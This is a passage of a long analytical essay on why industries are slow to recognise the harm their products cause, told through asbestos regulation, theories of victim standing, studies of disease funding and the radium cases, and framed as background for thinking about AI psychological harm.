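# What makes an industry recognise the harm its technology does: victims, evidence, cost, and the case of AI psychological harm

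## What recognition means and how long it has taken

Industries have often kept harmful products and processes in use for years or decades after the first credible warning. Asbestos, leaded petrol and tobacco are well-known cases, and people who study them disagree about what ends the delay. One explanation is that an industry acts once the harm reaches people who are prominent or who attract public sympathy. A second is that it acts once the evidence is clear. A third is cost, since a firm has reason to admit a harm when denying it becomes more expensive than admitting it. A fourth is pressure from organised groups such as unions, victims' associations and campaigning journalists. The same question now arises for AI psychological harm, which is damage to mental health linked to an AI product or to work on it, including delusions, suicidal crisis, dependence and trauma.

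### The five stages

All four explanations concern "recognition", and the word covers several events that can lie decades apart. It helps to separate five stages:

1. Private knowledge. People inside the industry know, or have good grounds to believe, that the product or process injures people.
2. Public acknowledgement. The industry admits as much in the open.
3. Change to the product or practice.
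4. Compensation. Injured people or their families receive money.
5. A binding rule, which compels the unwilling firms along with the willing ones.

Firms do not always follow this order. In the same year, a company may know of a harm, deny it in public, quietly alter the product and settle claims out of court. It may also install safeguards before anyone has established that there is a disease, as some British asbestos manufacturers did. A single date for recognition is therefore misleading. Two historians can agree on all the facts and still report lags that differ by several decades, because one counts to the first regulation and the other to the ban.

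The lag is the time from the first credible warning to a stated stage of recognition. Both dates are difficult to defend, but the starting date is usually harder.

### How the "Late lessons" reports dated warnings and actions

The fullest attempt to measure such delays is *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes (2001 and 2013) by the European Environment Agency, an EU body that informs policymakers. The 2001 volume has fourteen case studies, including radiation, asbestos, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and "mad cow disease" (BSE). Its *Introduction* lists four questions the editors put to each author: when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others then did or failed to do and when, what the costs and benefits were, and what lessons follow. The delay is the time between the first warning and the response. It mostly measures the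 wait for government action, so it corresponds roughly to the fifth stage. Private knowledge and compensation come up in the individual histories, but the editors did not time them separately.

*Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a European Environment Agency report, concluded that the gap between early warnings and action was often many years or decades, and in some cases more than a century. Adequate information frequently existed well before decisive action, but it either did not reach the people who had to decide or they discounted it. In the BSE case, Britain's agriculture ministry waited some 17 months before telling the Department of Health about the new cattle disease. Domingo Jiménez Beltrán, then the Agency's executive director, wrote in his preface that a lack of political will seemed to him an even more important factor than a lack of trusted information. If he was right,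 better evidence alone would not have shortened the delays by much.

The second volume added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan, tobacco smoke and other cases. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) concludes from nine histories of health hazards that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that some businesses obstructed action. The agency's *In conclusion* adds that delay can also occur without bad faith, because the technology has often changed by the time researchers confirm a harm, and its makers can then argue that the new version is safe.

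These conclusions should be discounted somewhat. Every case study in the 2001 volume concerns a hazard that turned out to be real. The second volume also covered false alarms, and its conclusion reports that a review of 88 alleged false alarms confirmed only four, though a list of allegations cannot show what share of all early warnings turn out to be wrong. The Agency also recruited authors who had taken part in the events, which it disclosed. Joe Farman, who wrote on the ozone layer, had discovered the ozone hole, and Morris Greenberg, co-author of the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of asbestos cancers. Finally, a historian who starts from a proven harm can nearly always find an early remark that looks like a warning. Grassl and Metz, in *Climate change*, place the first credible warning about carbon dioxide in 1897, when hardly anyone would have expected a government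 to restrict coal.

### Asbestos from the first warning to the first rules

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire and acid and can be spun like wool. Its dust causes asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that is very rare in people never exposed to the dust. Large-scale mining began in Canada in 1879. Most of what follows comes from the Agency's 2001 chapter by Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, and concerns Britain.

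In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old man with diseased lungs who said he was the last survivor of ten people in his workroom. Murray described the case to a government inquiry into industrial compensation in 1906, but added that he had heard firms were now taking precautions against the dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes, and nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work. By 1911 the British Factory Department had enough evidence, including an experiment on rats, to press firms for better ventilation. Its inquiries in 1912 and 1917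 found too little evidence to justify further action.

Insurers reached a different conclusion from much the same information. By 1918 companies in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers because of the "assumed injurious conditions" of the trade, as Hoffman (1918) recorded in *Mortality from Respiratory Diseases in Dusty Trades*, a bulletin of the US labour statistics bureau. *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States* attributes the refusals to the expected cost of the workers' illnesses. As the word "assumed" suggests, insurers could act on weaker evidence than inspectors, because an inspector had to justify a burden on an industry, whereas an insurer only had to suspect that a policy would lose money. The refusals protected the insurers but did not change conditions in the factories. Insurers later became less cautious, and claims for pollution in the United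 States, many of them over asbestos, brought the underwriters at Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

British action followed the death in Rochdale of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in the spinning room of Turner Brothers Asbestos. Her doctor diagnosed "asbestos poisoning" in 1922. At the inquest in 1924 the pathologist William Cooke testified that mineral particles from asbestos had caused the fatal scarring of her lungs, and he published the case. More reports followed, and in 1928, after a Glasgow health officer drew attention to another sick worker, the Factory Inspectorate ordered the inquiry that became the report of Merewether and Price (1930). Edward Merewether examined 363 workers and found asbestosis in about a quarter of them. The rate rose from zero among those with less than four years in the trade to 66% among those with 20 years or more. Since he examined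 only people still at work, and the sickest had left, the true rates were probably higher.

The world's first asbestos dust rules and compensation scheme came in 1931. According to Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* (1998), inspectors and manufacturers settled the technical measures during 1930, and officials sent them to the Trades Union Congress for comment only the following April. The rules covered the dustiest parts of manufacturing and left out people who used asbestos products, such as insulation workers, whose risk later proved greater. The inspectorate brought two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

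### Computing the lag

Bartrip mainly disputes the starting date. He argues that the early warnings seem prominent only because historians have collected them in one place. The 1899 inspectors' report had less than six lines on asbestos in its 536 pages. Thomas Oliver, a leading authority on occupational disease, devoted more than a hundred pages of one book to dusty trades without mentioning asbestos. The asbestos industry employed fewer than 4,000 people in 1921. Bartrip sees no compelling evidence until the late 1920s, and he argues that officials then acted quickly, taking three years from the opening of the inquiry to the regulations.

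Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to his critics, Bartrip acknowledged that Turner & Newall, which owned Turner Brothers, had given him support and free access to its archive. Greenberg (2008), in *Selikoff, asbestos and "la trahison des clercs"*, calls the accusation of hindsight a "facile ploy" of the industry's allies. Bartrip argues persuasively that nobody had proof in 1898, but Deane's report was a signal, meaning a pattern that justifies investigation without establishing a cause. Deane wrote that convincing proof would need comparative statistics of deaths, which inspectors lacked the time and opportunity to gather. Thirty years later, one doctor settled the matter by examining 363 workers. So 1898 is a fair date from which to expect investigation, but 1924 or 1928 is a fairer date from which to expect regulation.

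The table gives both counts for Britain, using Cooke's 1924 case as the later start.

| Stage | Event | Year | Years from 1898 | Years from 1924 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change to practice, partial | Inspector praises ventilation at a large Lancashire works | 1906 | 8 | 18 before |
| Private knowledge, at the latest | Inquest on a Turner Brothers worker | 1924 | 26 | 0 |
| Public acknowledgement | Manufacturers' agreements on dust appear in print | 1931 | 33 | 7 |
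| Compensation | Scheme for asbestosis | 1931 | 33 | 7 |
| Binding rule | Dust regulations | 1931 | 33 | 7 |
| Binding rule, complete | Government adopts ban on all asbestos | 1998 | 100 | 74 |

For one substance in one country, the lag ranges from eight years to a hundred. The row for private knowledge is the least certain because it depends on which papers survive. Kershaw's 1922 diagnosis is now in the company's archive, so someone at the firm may have known about it two years before the inquest.

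### The cancers

Recognition had to start again with each new disease. American doctors described a lung cancer in a man with asbestosis in 1935, and few people took notice. According to *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a 1975 lecture, suspicion grew when Merewether reported in 1949 that 13.2% of autopsies on people with asbestosis had shown lung cancer, against 1.3% for silicosis, a lung disease caused by a different dust. By then the leading asbestos firms had noticed an unusual rise in such deaths, as Tweedale and Hansen (1998) report in *Protecting the workers*. In 1953 Turner Brothers asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to study its Rochdale workers. He found ten times the expected rate of lung cancer among those with long exposure, and published his findings in 1955 although the directors tried to stop him.

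Germany made asbestos lung cancer a compensable disease in 1943, eight years after the first case report. Britain took about fifty years, and then compensated only patients who also had asbestosis. Politics surely explains some of the difference, but the evidence also got worse with time. Lung cancer was still uncommon when German officials made their decision. Smoking then raised the background rate, meaning how often the disease occurs in people not exposed to asbestos, and this made it much harder to attribute any one patient's cancer to asbestos.

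Mesothelioma had no such competing explanation. In 1960 the pathologist Christopher Wagner and his colleagues in South Africa published 47 cases and traced asbestos exposure in all but two, including people who had played on waste dumps as children. Britain accepted mesothelioma as an occupational disease in 1966, but the asbestos ban took another 32 years. A Dutch study that Gee and Greenberg cite estimated that banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared some 34,000 victims and saved 41 billion guilders.

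The last stretch was long partly because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. By the time researchers had measured the effect of a given dust level, factories had become cleaner, and companies could say that the danger was over without anyone being able to refute them for another few decades.

### The 1982 documentary and the bans

Television programmes in 1971 and 1975 about a Yorkshire asbestos mill helped bring about a government inquiry, which reported in 1979. It recommended lower dust limits, licences for removal work, and a ban on blue asbestos, which the industry had already withdrawn. The government did little with the recommendations for three years.

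On 20 July 1982 ITV broadcast *Alice – A Fight for Life*, about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old with a five-year-old daughter, who was dying of mesothelioma. She had worked at the same mill when she was 17, for three months or nine, depending on the account. Within a week the government halved the permitted asbestos exposure and began to carry out the 1979 recommendations, according to Menéndez-Navarro in *Alice—A Fight for Life (1982) and the Public Perception*. Asbestos companies lost £60 million in share value, according to Turton in *The 25th Anniversary of Alice*.

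Neither Turton nor David Gee is a neutral witness. Turton worked on the film, and Gee appeared in it and says in the Agency's chapter that it had an immediate impact. But the industry's publicist, Wilf Penney, agreed with them. In a passage that the Asbestos Law Partnership reproduces in *35 Years Since Alice A Fight For Life Documentary*, he said that earlier programmes had left little lasting impression, whereas this "highly personalised" film was a blockbuster. Doll objected that it was unscientific and emotional. The film changed when ministers acted, but it can hardly have done so by settling the science, because the recommendations were already written and mesothelioma had been an accepted disease for sixteen years.

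Sweden banned blue asbestos in 1973, as *The Tale of Asbestos in Sweden 1972–1986* records. Germany banned asbestos in 1993 and France in 1997. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998 that took effect in 1999, the year the EU also agreed to a ban.

### High-status and sympathetic victims

Jefferson was a sympathetic victim, someone the public sees as blameless and deserving of protection. She was not a high-status victim, someone with wealth, fame, office or standing in the industry. The two kinds of victim can influence different people, though discussions of whose suffering counts tend to treat them as one. An executive may change a product because a colleague or friend has fallen ill, without the public ever hearing of it. A sympathetic victim is more likely to move jurors and legislators, but they first have to learn about her, usually from a journalist, lawyer or campaigner.

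The asbestos record contains both kinds. The 1982 film also featured the actor Steve McQueen, who had died of an asbestos disease in 1980. His death did not lead Britain to act on the shelved recommendations, although British ministers may have felt little connection to an American film star. In May 2000, when the ban was already in force, the family of a London surgeon who had breathed asbestos dust in hospital tunnels as a trainee received £1.15 million. English courts base such awards partly on lost earnings, so a victim's higher income can raise the compensation without any appeal to sympathy.

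Sympathetic victims did little to bring recognition when few people knew about them. In 1965 researchers in London published a study of 76 people with mesothelioma. Of those who had neither worked with asbestos nor lived with someone who did, a third had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. People could hardly be blamed for living near a factory, and some had been children at the time. The first factory neighbour to win damages from the asbestos manufacturer Turner & Newall did so thirty years after the study.

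## The view that recognition depends on who is harmed

On this view, if two groups of people suffer similar injuries and the evidence is similar, an industry will respond sooner to the group with more standing. Standing here means the victims' status combined with the sympathy they attract. The main ideas come from work on other subjects, chiefly crime victims, lawsuits and public policy, and need some adaptation to apply to industries.

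### The ideal victim

The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie (1986), in *Ideal Victim*, asked why people sympathise with some crime victims more than with others. He imagined an old woman walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister. A big man hits her on the head, grabs her purse and spends the money on drugs. Christie compared her with a young man whom an acquaintance hits in a bar. Most people would feel more sympathy for the old woman, even if the young man had worse injuries.

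Christie asked who most readily receives "the complete and legitimate status of being a victim". The University of Law, a British law school, lists his five criteria. The victim is weak, is doing something respectable, and is somewhere nobody could blame them for being. The offender is "big" and "bad", and a stranger to the victim.

Victim status also depends on how people describe what happened. Christie opens his chapter, reprinted in *The Ideal Victim* (2022), by recalling a race to a lake in Finland that he lost to another criminologist. He felt like a loser until he learned that the man was a Swedish running champion, and then decided he had been a victim.

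Industrial injuries fit these criteria awkwardly. A company is big, but it is often the victim's employer rather than a stranger, and many people regard it as respectable. Others can say that a worker accepted the risk along with the wages. Someone who fell ill from living near an asbestos factory comes much closer to the ideal, yet such neighbours waited decades for damages. This may be because, as Christie argued, victims also need power and visibility before society accepts them as victims. Weak people attract sympathy but find it hard to get a hearing.

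### Naming, blaming and claiming

The old woman in Christie's example knows that someone has attacked her. People with an industrial disease often have no idea that anyone has harmed them. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path from an injury to a dispute into three steps:

- Naming. A person comes to see an experience as an injury.
- Blaming. The person holds someone else responsible and believes that something could be done about it.
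- Claiming. The person takes the grievance to whoever they blame and asks for a remedy.

If the other side refuses, even partly or by stalling, there is a dispute.

Their main example of naming is asbestosis. Shipyard workers who installed insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. According to Felstiner and colleagues, asbestosis became an acknowledged disease and a basis for compensation only when these workers began to see their condition as a problem. This history is too simple, since Britain had set up a compensation scheme in 1931, but it does explain how a workforce can include many sick people but hardly any who complain.

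Only a small fraction of injuries lead to a dispute, and most drop out early. Some people never notice the injury, and others complain to friends but never to the party responsible. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury, and less likely to complain if they do. Felstiner and colleagues also expect class, education, work and social networks to affect who gets through each step from injury to dispute. They proposed this mostly as a subject for research and suggested how to test it. In their example, 30% of people exposed to radiation develop cancer, but only 10% know that they are ill. If schooling has no effect on who gets cancer, but those who know they are ill have had more schooling than those who don't, then schooling probably affects awareness.

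If this view is right, complaint files and court records underrepresent people with low social standing. A company could truthfully report few complaints even if many of its customers or workers were ill. Free legal help would do little to correct this, because it mainly benefits people who have already named their injury and blamed someone for it.

A single case can prompt many others. Felstiner and colleagues describe a woman in Chicago who explained on television how she had won damages from the police for a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then called the station with similar stories. Other women could learn from the programme that they had been wronged and could seek a remedy. It may also have made viewers sympathetic.

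Their account also helps explain why one stage of recognition, such as compensation, may not lead to another, such as a change in practice. Some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts award only money for unintentional injuries. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that workers' compensation laws, which American states adopted early in the twentieth century, may have encouraged workers to leave safety to their employers. If so, compensation would have delayed changes in practice.

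### Deserving and undeserving groups

Once a claim reaches government, officials must decide whom to help and who should bear the burden. Schneider and Ingram (1993), in *Social Construction of Target Populations*, argue that elected officials consider a group's power and its public image, meaning the stereotypes other people hold about it. Combining power and image gives four types of group. Policy also influences whom each group sees as responsible for its problems.

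| Group | Power and image | Examples from 1993 | What policy implies about the group's problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | Powerful, well regarded | Business, scientists, veterans | They are important public problems |
| Contenders | Powerful, poorly regarded | The rich, big unions | They conflict with other people's interests |
| Dependents | Weak, well regarded | Children, mothers, disabled people | The private sector should deal with them |
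| Deviants | Weak, poorly regarded | Criminals, drug addicts | They are the person's own responsibility |

Schneider and Ingram do not expect dependents, who resemble sympathetic victims, to do especially well. Officials want to appear to be on their side but dislike spending money on people without power, so they prefer symbolic measures, or offer information when the group needs resources. This suggests that sympathetic victims of industrial harm would receive expressions of concern fairly quickly but a binding rule much later, unless they had powerful allies. High-status victims would have more influence over the rule.

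Business is among the advantaged groups, on which Schneider and Ingram expect officials to place fewer burdens than would be justified. When officials propose a costly rule, firms fight it, arguing that it will not work or should target someone else. The people it would protect often support it less than one might expect, because they are unsure that it will help them. Victims therefore need enough standing relative to the company they blame, and even blameless victims may not have it against a popular employer.

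A group's image can also change. Schneider and Ingram observed in 1993 that some Americans regarded people with AIDS as little better than criminals. The public could see them differently once it knew that the victims included children, haemophiliacs, heterosexuals and the basketball player Magic Johnson. The example doesn't show whether Johnson's fame or sympathy for the children mattered more.

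Campaigners choose their cases with this in mind. *The Logic of Victimhood* (Weese, 2024) describes how human rights lawyers tend to bring cases on behalf of blameless people, who attract the public support needed to win. The lawyers hope everyone will benefit from the precedent, but governments can write exceptions into it. New York City, for example, paid for lawyers in immigration cases but excluded poor defendants convicted of any of 170 crimes. A safety rule could similarly protect the children whose cases prompted it but leave out adults with the same injury.

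The theory cannot explain why a government treated a group well if an analyst calls the group "deserving" because of that treatment. Robert Lieberman called the argument circular in an exchange with Ingram and Schneider, *Social Construction (Continued)*. They replied that they wanted to understand how images shape policy, which then affects how citizens see themselves and whether they take part in politics. That is a reasonable account of influence in both directions, but testing it still requires a measure of each group's image that does not depend on the policy. In their 1993 article, Ingram and Schneider suggested using surveys and texts to measure these images, and admitted that nobody had yet studied how elected officials saw the groups. Pierce, Siddiki and colleagues, in *Social Construction and Policy Design*, counted 111 empirical applications of the theory up to 2013. Yet nearly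 25 years after the original article, Kreitzer and Smith wrote in *Reproducible and Replicable* that nobody had systematically sorted politically important groups into the four types.

### How standing could shorten the delay

Taken together, these works suggest four ways in which standing might bring recognition forward:

1. Belief. Someone reports that a product has made them ill, and a doctor, inspector or manager has to decide whether to take the report seriously. They are more likely to do so if the person seems respectable and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.
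2. Press coverage. Journalists choose which cases to report. Their stories put pressure on officials and also help other people to name their own injuries.
3. Personal acquaintance. Executives, ministers and editors mostly know people from similar backgrounds. When the harm reaches a colleague or a relative, they hear about it without waiting for a study or a newspaper article.
4. Fault. A company can often point to something else about the victim, who may have smoked, ignored the instructions or been ill already. This is a much weaker defence when the victim is a child or a bystander.

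None of this requires anyone to be callous. A manager may sincerely believe that a complaint is baseless, yet reach that conclusion more quickly for some people's complaints than for others'. Personal acquaintance is probably where high status should matter most, but it is also probably the hardest of the four to study, since private conversations seldom leave records. Researchers have much better data on press coverage and on the effects of blaming patients for their illness.

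### Press coverage and research money

*Whose deaths matter?* (Armstrong, Carpenter and Hojnacki, 2006) compares nineteen years of US print and broadcast coverage of seven diseases with the number of deaths from each disease, who was dying, and which organisations were active on it. The number of sufferers and who they were both helped to explain the coverage. Newspapers and broadcasters paid much less attention to diseases that affect Black people more than white people. Diseases that interested more organisations generally received more attention, though this depended on the kind of organisation.

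This is fairly good evidence that coverage depends on more than the number of deaths, but the data cover only seven diseases, even though they span nineteen years. The racial pattern of a disease changes slowly, so its effect is difficult to separate from that of other lasting features, such as how familiar the disease is or how quickly it kills.

Rachel Kahn Best's *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012) compares more diseases, 53 in all, from 1989 to 2007. It uses figures on federal research spending, deaths, the finances of patient organisations and testimony to Congress. Every $1,000 that campaigners spent on lobbying for a disease was associated with about $25,000 more in government spending on it the following year, according to Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?*. The lobbying may not have caused the increase, since campaigners may lobby harder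 when they expect the money to come.

The more relevant result is that funding for lung and liver cancer, which kill large numbers of people, grew by less each year than Best's model predicted from deaths and advocacy. Blame may explain this, because many people associate the two cancers with smoking and drinking and so hold the patients partly responsible. The Society Pages, a sociology website, contrasts them with muscular dystrophy, whose patients appear to be ill through no fault of their own. The model already allowed for advocacy, so weaker campaigning cannot easily explain the whole shortfall. But officials could have had other reasons, such as a belief that helping people to stop smoking would save more lives than research into treatment.

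Best's explanation is that campaigners changed how officials thought about research money. Officials had seen themselves as paying scientists for the benefit of the public, but they came to see patients with particular diseases as the recipients, so it seemed natural to ask which patients deserved the money. Best also told Medical Xpress, in *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012), that people with pancreatic cancer lose out because they often die too soon to tell their stories. Nobody blames them for their illness, but like the neighbours of the asbestos factory, they lack visibility.

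This view has trouble explaining AIDS. The disease was heavily stigmatised, yet it received more research money than any other after activists protested against the government's weak early response. Sympathy for some of its victims may have contributed, but a stigmatised group seems unlikely to have come first if standing had been decisive. Organised pressure can apparently sometimes make up for low standing. AIDS also appears to be unusual. Armstrong and colleagues warn that many conclusions drawn from it do not hold for other diseases, and Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy* reports that Best's 2019 book *Common Enemies* treats it as the exception among campaigns that mostly neglect stigmatised diseases.

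The success of the AIDS campaign also led officials to give deaths more weight when setting budgets. Groups representing other patients complained that they were getting fewer "dollars per death", and Congress pressed the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder, to match spending on each disease more closely to the number of deaths it caused. During this period, officials paid more attention to both how many people had died and whether patients were deserving.

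A later study by Best and Alina Arseniev-Koehler measured stigma directly in 4.7 million news articles from 1980 to 2018, as the American Sociological Association reports in *Stigma Has Declined for Chronic Diseases but Not for Mental Illnesses*. They used word embeddings, which represent each word by the words that appear near it, to measure how closely the articles linked 106 diseases to immorality, disgust and bad character. By the end of the period, chronic diseases such as cancer had lost most of these associations, but mental illnesses had kept theirs despite better treatment and determined campaigning. People who already connect mental illness with a person's character may be inclined to look for the cause of AI psychological harm in the user.

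### The identified-victim experiments

Psychologists have tested the related idea that a single identified person moves people more than many anonymous ones. In the best-known study, *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006), 121 people at a Pennsylvania university each received five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then a letter inviting them to donate to Save the Children. Some letters gave facts about hunger in Africa, and others had a picture and short description of a little girl. People who read about the girl gave $2.83 on average, while those who read the facts gave $1.17.

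Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In this group, donations for the girl fell to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. The lesson therefore made people less generous overall. The results gave less support to the idea that sympathy explained the difference in donations, because participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two versions of the letter.

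A picture also shows details such as the victim's age, sex and race. To exclude the effect of such details, Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, identified victims without describing them. In one experiment, some participants lost their money, and those who kept theirs could share it with a victim known only by a number. They gave more when the number had already been drawn than when it had yet to be drawn. An appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, likewise raised more when it stated that a family "has been selected" than when it stated that one "will be selected", although neither version revealed which family.

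More recent and much larger studies have failed to find the effect. Maier and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the Save the Children study, according to FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in an online atlas of replications. They estimated that identifying the victim accounted for none of the variation in donations, and for 0.3% at most. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, recruited 2,003 Americans online to repeat a 2005 experiment by Kogut and Ritov. In the original, a single sick child with a name and a face had attracted more help than an unidentified child or a group. The replication found no such advantage. Both teams registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

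Majumder and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations of at most $5, and many people chose the maximum, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. But other results also suggest that identifying a victim has little effect on giving. Majumder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 41 earlier effects, which found a correlation of only 0.05 between the two. A reanalysis that allowed for unpublished null results reduced that correlation almost to zero. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports four experiments in which identified victims evoked stronger feelings but did not reliably attract larger donations. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Its measures included support for policies, which is closer than charity to what campaigners against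 an industry need.

These failures count against the claim that a single face is enough to move people, but not against the claim that some groups matter more to people than others, because the experiments mostly kept the group the same. In the Save the Children study, both letters asked for help for hungry people in Africa, and only the presentation differed. To test whether a group's standing matters, a study would need to keep the presentation the same and change the group.

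Majumder and colleagues tested this by describing some of the sick children as American and others as Russian. Their American participants offered the Russian children slightly less, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They offered the American children no more than children whose nationality they did not know, so the result looks more like a penalty for outsiders than a reward for insiders. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, found a larger preference, of about half a standard deviation, when 1,403 Americans divided money between a charity for children in their own country and one for children elsewhere. Nationality is only one kind of group membership, and neither experiment varied the victims' wealth or fame, or whether they were to blame for their condition.

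The industry's publicist attributed the impact of the 1982 asbestos documentary about Alice Jefferson to its personal approach. Since the replications, the laboratory evidence no longer gives much reason to think that any effect the film had came from Jefferson's being a single, identifiable person. The film may well have been effective, however, and an experiment in which isolated individuals decide what to do with $5 captures little of the pressure that a prominent television programme can put on ministers.

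### From donors and editors to companies

All this evidence is indirect because it concerns editors, legislators and donors, who can respond to a disease without admitting that they caused it. A manufacturer that acknowledges a harm may face lawsuits and lose a profitable product, so it has more reason to resist and to dispute the victims' account. The victims' standing might therefore matter less inside a company than in a newsroom. It could also matter more, if the company's main defence is to blame the victims and that defence fails when the public considers them blameless.

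Disease studies are also limited here because diseases differ in many ways besides who gets them. Lung cancer and muscular dystrophy, for example, have different causes, treatments and prospects for research. Comparing groups injured by the same technology is more informative, and radium, the Boeing 737 MAX and tobacco smoke each allow such a comparison.

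## Three technologies with two groups of victims each

Radium damages bone in the same way whether a factory worker or a millionaire swallows it. If a manufacturer or government treats the two victims differently, the reason cannot be biological and may well be their social standing.

The main weakness of comparing victims of the same technology is that the injuries rarely happen at the same time. Doctors and investigators learn from the first victims, so they already know what to look for in later ones. With radium and the Boeing 737 MAX, the victims with more standing came later, so they should have received a quicker response whether standing or evidence matters. Dates help to separate the two explanations. If a regulator had started to act before a prominent victim fell ill, his prominence cannot have prompted it to start.

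The three cases are also famous, partly because of who the victims were. A technology that injured only obscure people and never changed would be unlikely to be among them. The cases can therefore show how the victims' standing mattered in particular instances, but not how often it matters in general.

### The radium dial painters

In 1917 young women in Orange, New Jersey, began painting watch and instrument dials with a luminous paint that contained radium. Their employer, which took the name U.S. Radium Corporation in 1921, told them to bring the brush to a point with their lips. According to *The radium girls and the press* (Kovarik and Neuzil, 1996), Grace Fryer, who worked there until 1920, thought she did this about six times per dial. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, so some of what the women swallowed settled in their bones and kept irradiating them. About two years after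 leaving, Fryer began to lose her teeth and an abscess formed in her jaw. Four other workers died between 1922 and 1924. Doctors recorded the causes as phosphorus poisoning, mouth ulcers and syphilis.

U.S. Radium had good reason to suspect the paint by June 1924. That month Cecil Drinker, a Harvard physiologist the company had hired to inspect the factory, reported that the workers were heavily contaminated and recommended protective measures. The company's president, Arthur Roeder, disputed the findings and refused to let Drinker publish them. Meanwhile, the state labour department had a copy of the report with the statement that "every girl is in perfect condition", and the physician Alice Hamilton asked the Drinkers whether Roeder could have forged it. Drinker published the real findings in 1925, although the company had threatened legal action.

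The company also blamed the women's general health. In a June 1928 letter, which Rowland reprints in *Radium in Humans* (1994), its president wrote that the firm had, as an act of kindness, employed "cripples" and other people unfit for other work. He complained that the public now blamed radium for whatever these employees suffered from. The diagnosis of syphilis further damaged the reputation of Amelia Maggia, who had died in 1922. Her sisters, also dial painters, had her body exhumed in October 1927, and the autopsy showed that her bones were highly radioactive.

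Edwin Leman, a chemist at U.S. Radium with a doctorate from the University of Chicago, had much more standing in the industry, and he died too. He had worked with radium for 14 years when aplastic anaemia killed him in June 1925. Coursey (2022), in *The National Bureau of Standards and the Radium Dial Painters*, considers this the first case to bring focused attention to radium poisoning. Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, asked Sabin von Sochocky, who had invented the paint and once run the company, to help with the autopsy. They found radium in several organs, and von Sochocky suggested examining the dial painters as well. Eleven days after Leman's death, the two men measured radiation from Sarah Maillefer, a painter who died that week.

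Von Sochocky had presumably known Leman at the company, so this may be an example of the effect of personal acquaintance. But other people were already investigating. The dentist Theodor Blum had described "radium jaw" in a dial painter in 1924. In May 1925 Frederick Hoffman, the statistician who had recorded insurers' refusals to cover asbestos workers, presented a paper on the women's illness to the American Medical Association. The company also went on denying responsibility for another three years after Leman's death.

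Fryer needed two years to find a lawyer willing to sue. Raymond Berry filed her case in May 1927, four other women joined it, and each asked for $250,000. In April 1928 the judge postponed the case until September, after the company's lawyers said that many of their witnesses would be in Europe for the summer. Walter Lippmann, editor of the *New York World*, had taken up the case at Hamilton's request and attacked the delay in two editorials. The court moved the trial up to June, and U.S. Radium settled a few days before it was due to start. Each woman received $10,000, $600 a year for life, and her medical costs. The company did not admit liability. A federal conference that December set up committees to study the trade but imposed no rules.

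Publicity about sympathetic victims therefore helped to bring compensation. But it came too late to explain the most important change in practice, which was to stop pointing brushes with the lips. By its president's account, U.S. Radium forbade this in about 1924, and other firms had largely followed by 1926, after doctors had begun to publish. Rowland knew of no radium-induced cancer in anyone who entered the trade after 1925. A federal survey published in 1929 counted 33 poisoned dial painters, 15 of whom had died. But workers were still taking in radium. Coursey reports that government physicists who tested dial painters in 1929 and 1930 found as much as 3.5 micrograms in people who had started after 1926, which was 35 times the limit experts proposed in 1941.

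### Eben Byers and the order against Radithor

Eben Byers chaired a Pittsburgh company that made iron pipe and had won the US amateur golf championship in 1906. After he hurt his arm in 1927, a physiotherapist prescribed Radithor, a bottled water containing radium. Byers drank about 1,400 bottles and sent cases of it to friends. He died on 31 March 1932, after surgeons had removed most of both jaws. Time magazine wrote that his prominence made the death "a great scandal".

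The US government started proceedings against Radithor's manufacturer, William Bailey, more than two years before Byers died. The dates come mainly from the Federal Trade Commission's official record, *Bailey Radium Laboratories, Incorporated* (1932). Many accounts nevertheless credit this scandal with ending the trade in radium tonics. Rowland writes that Radithor "met its end" after Byers died, and Macklis (1993), in *The Great Radium Scandal*, adds that the affair helped to bring in modern regulation of radioactive materials.

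| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February 1930 | Commission issues its complaint against Bailey |
| About October 1930 | Byers begins to have pains in his jaw |
| September 1931 | Commission lawyer interviews Byers |
| 29 September 1931 | Bailey stops contesting the case |
| 19 December 1931 | Commission issues its order |
| 31 March 1932 | Byers dies |

The Commission began its case about eight months before Byers's symptoms appeared. Its interest extended beyond Radithor, since the Federal Trade Commission's *American Radium Products Company* (1933) records a complaint against another radium business six days earlier.

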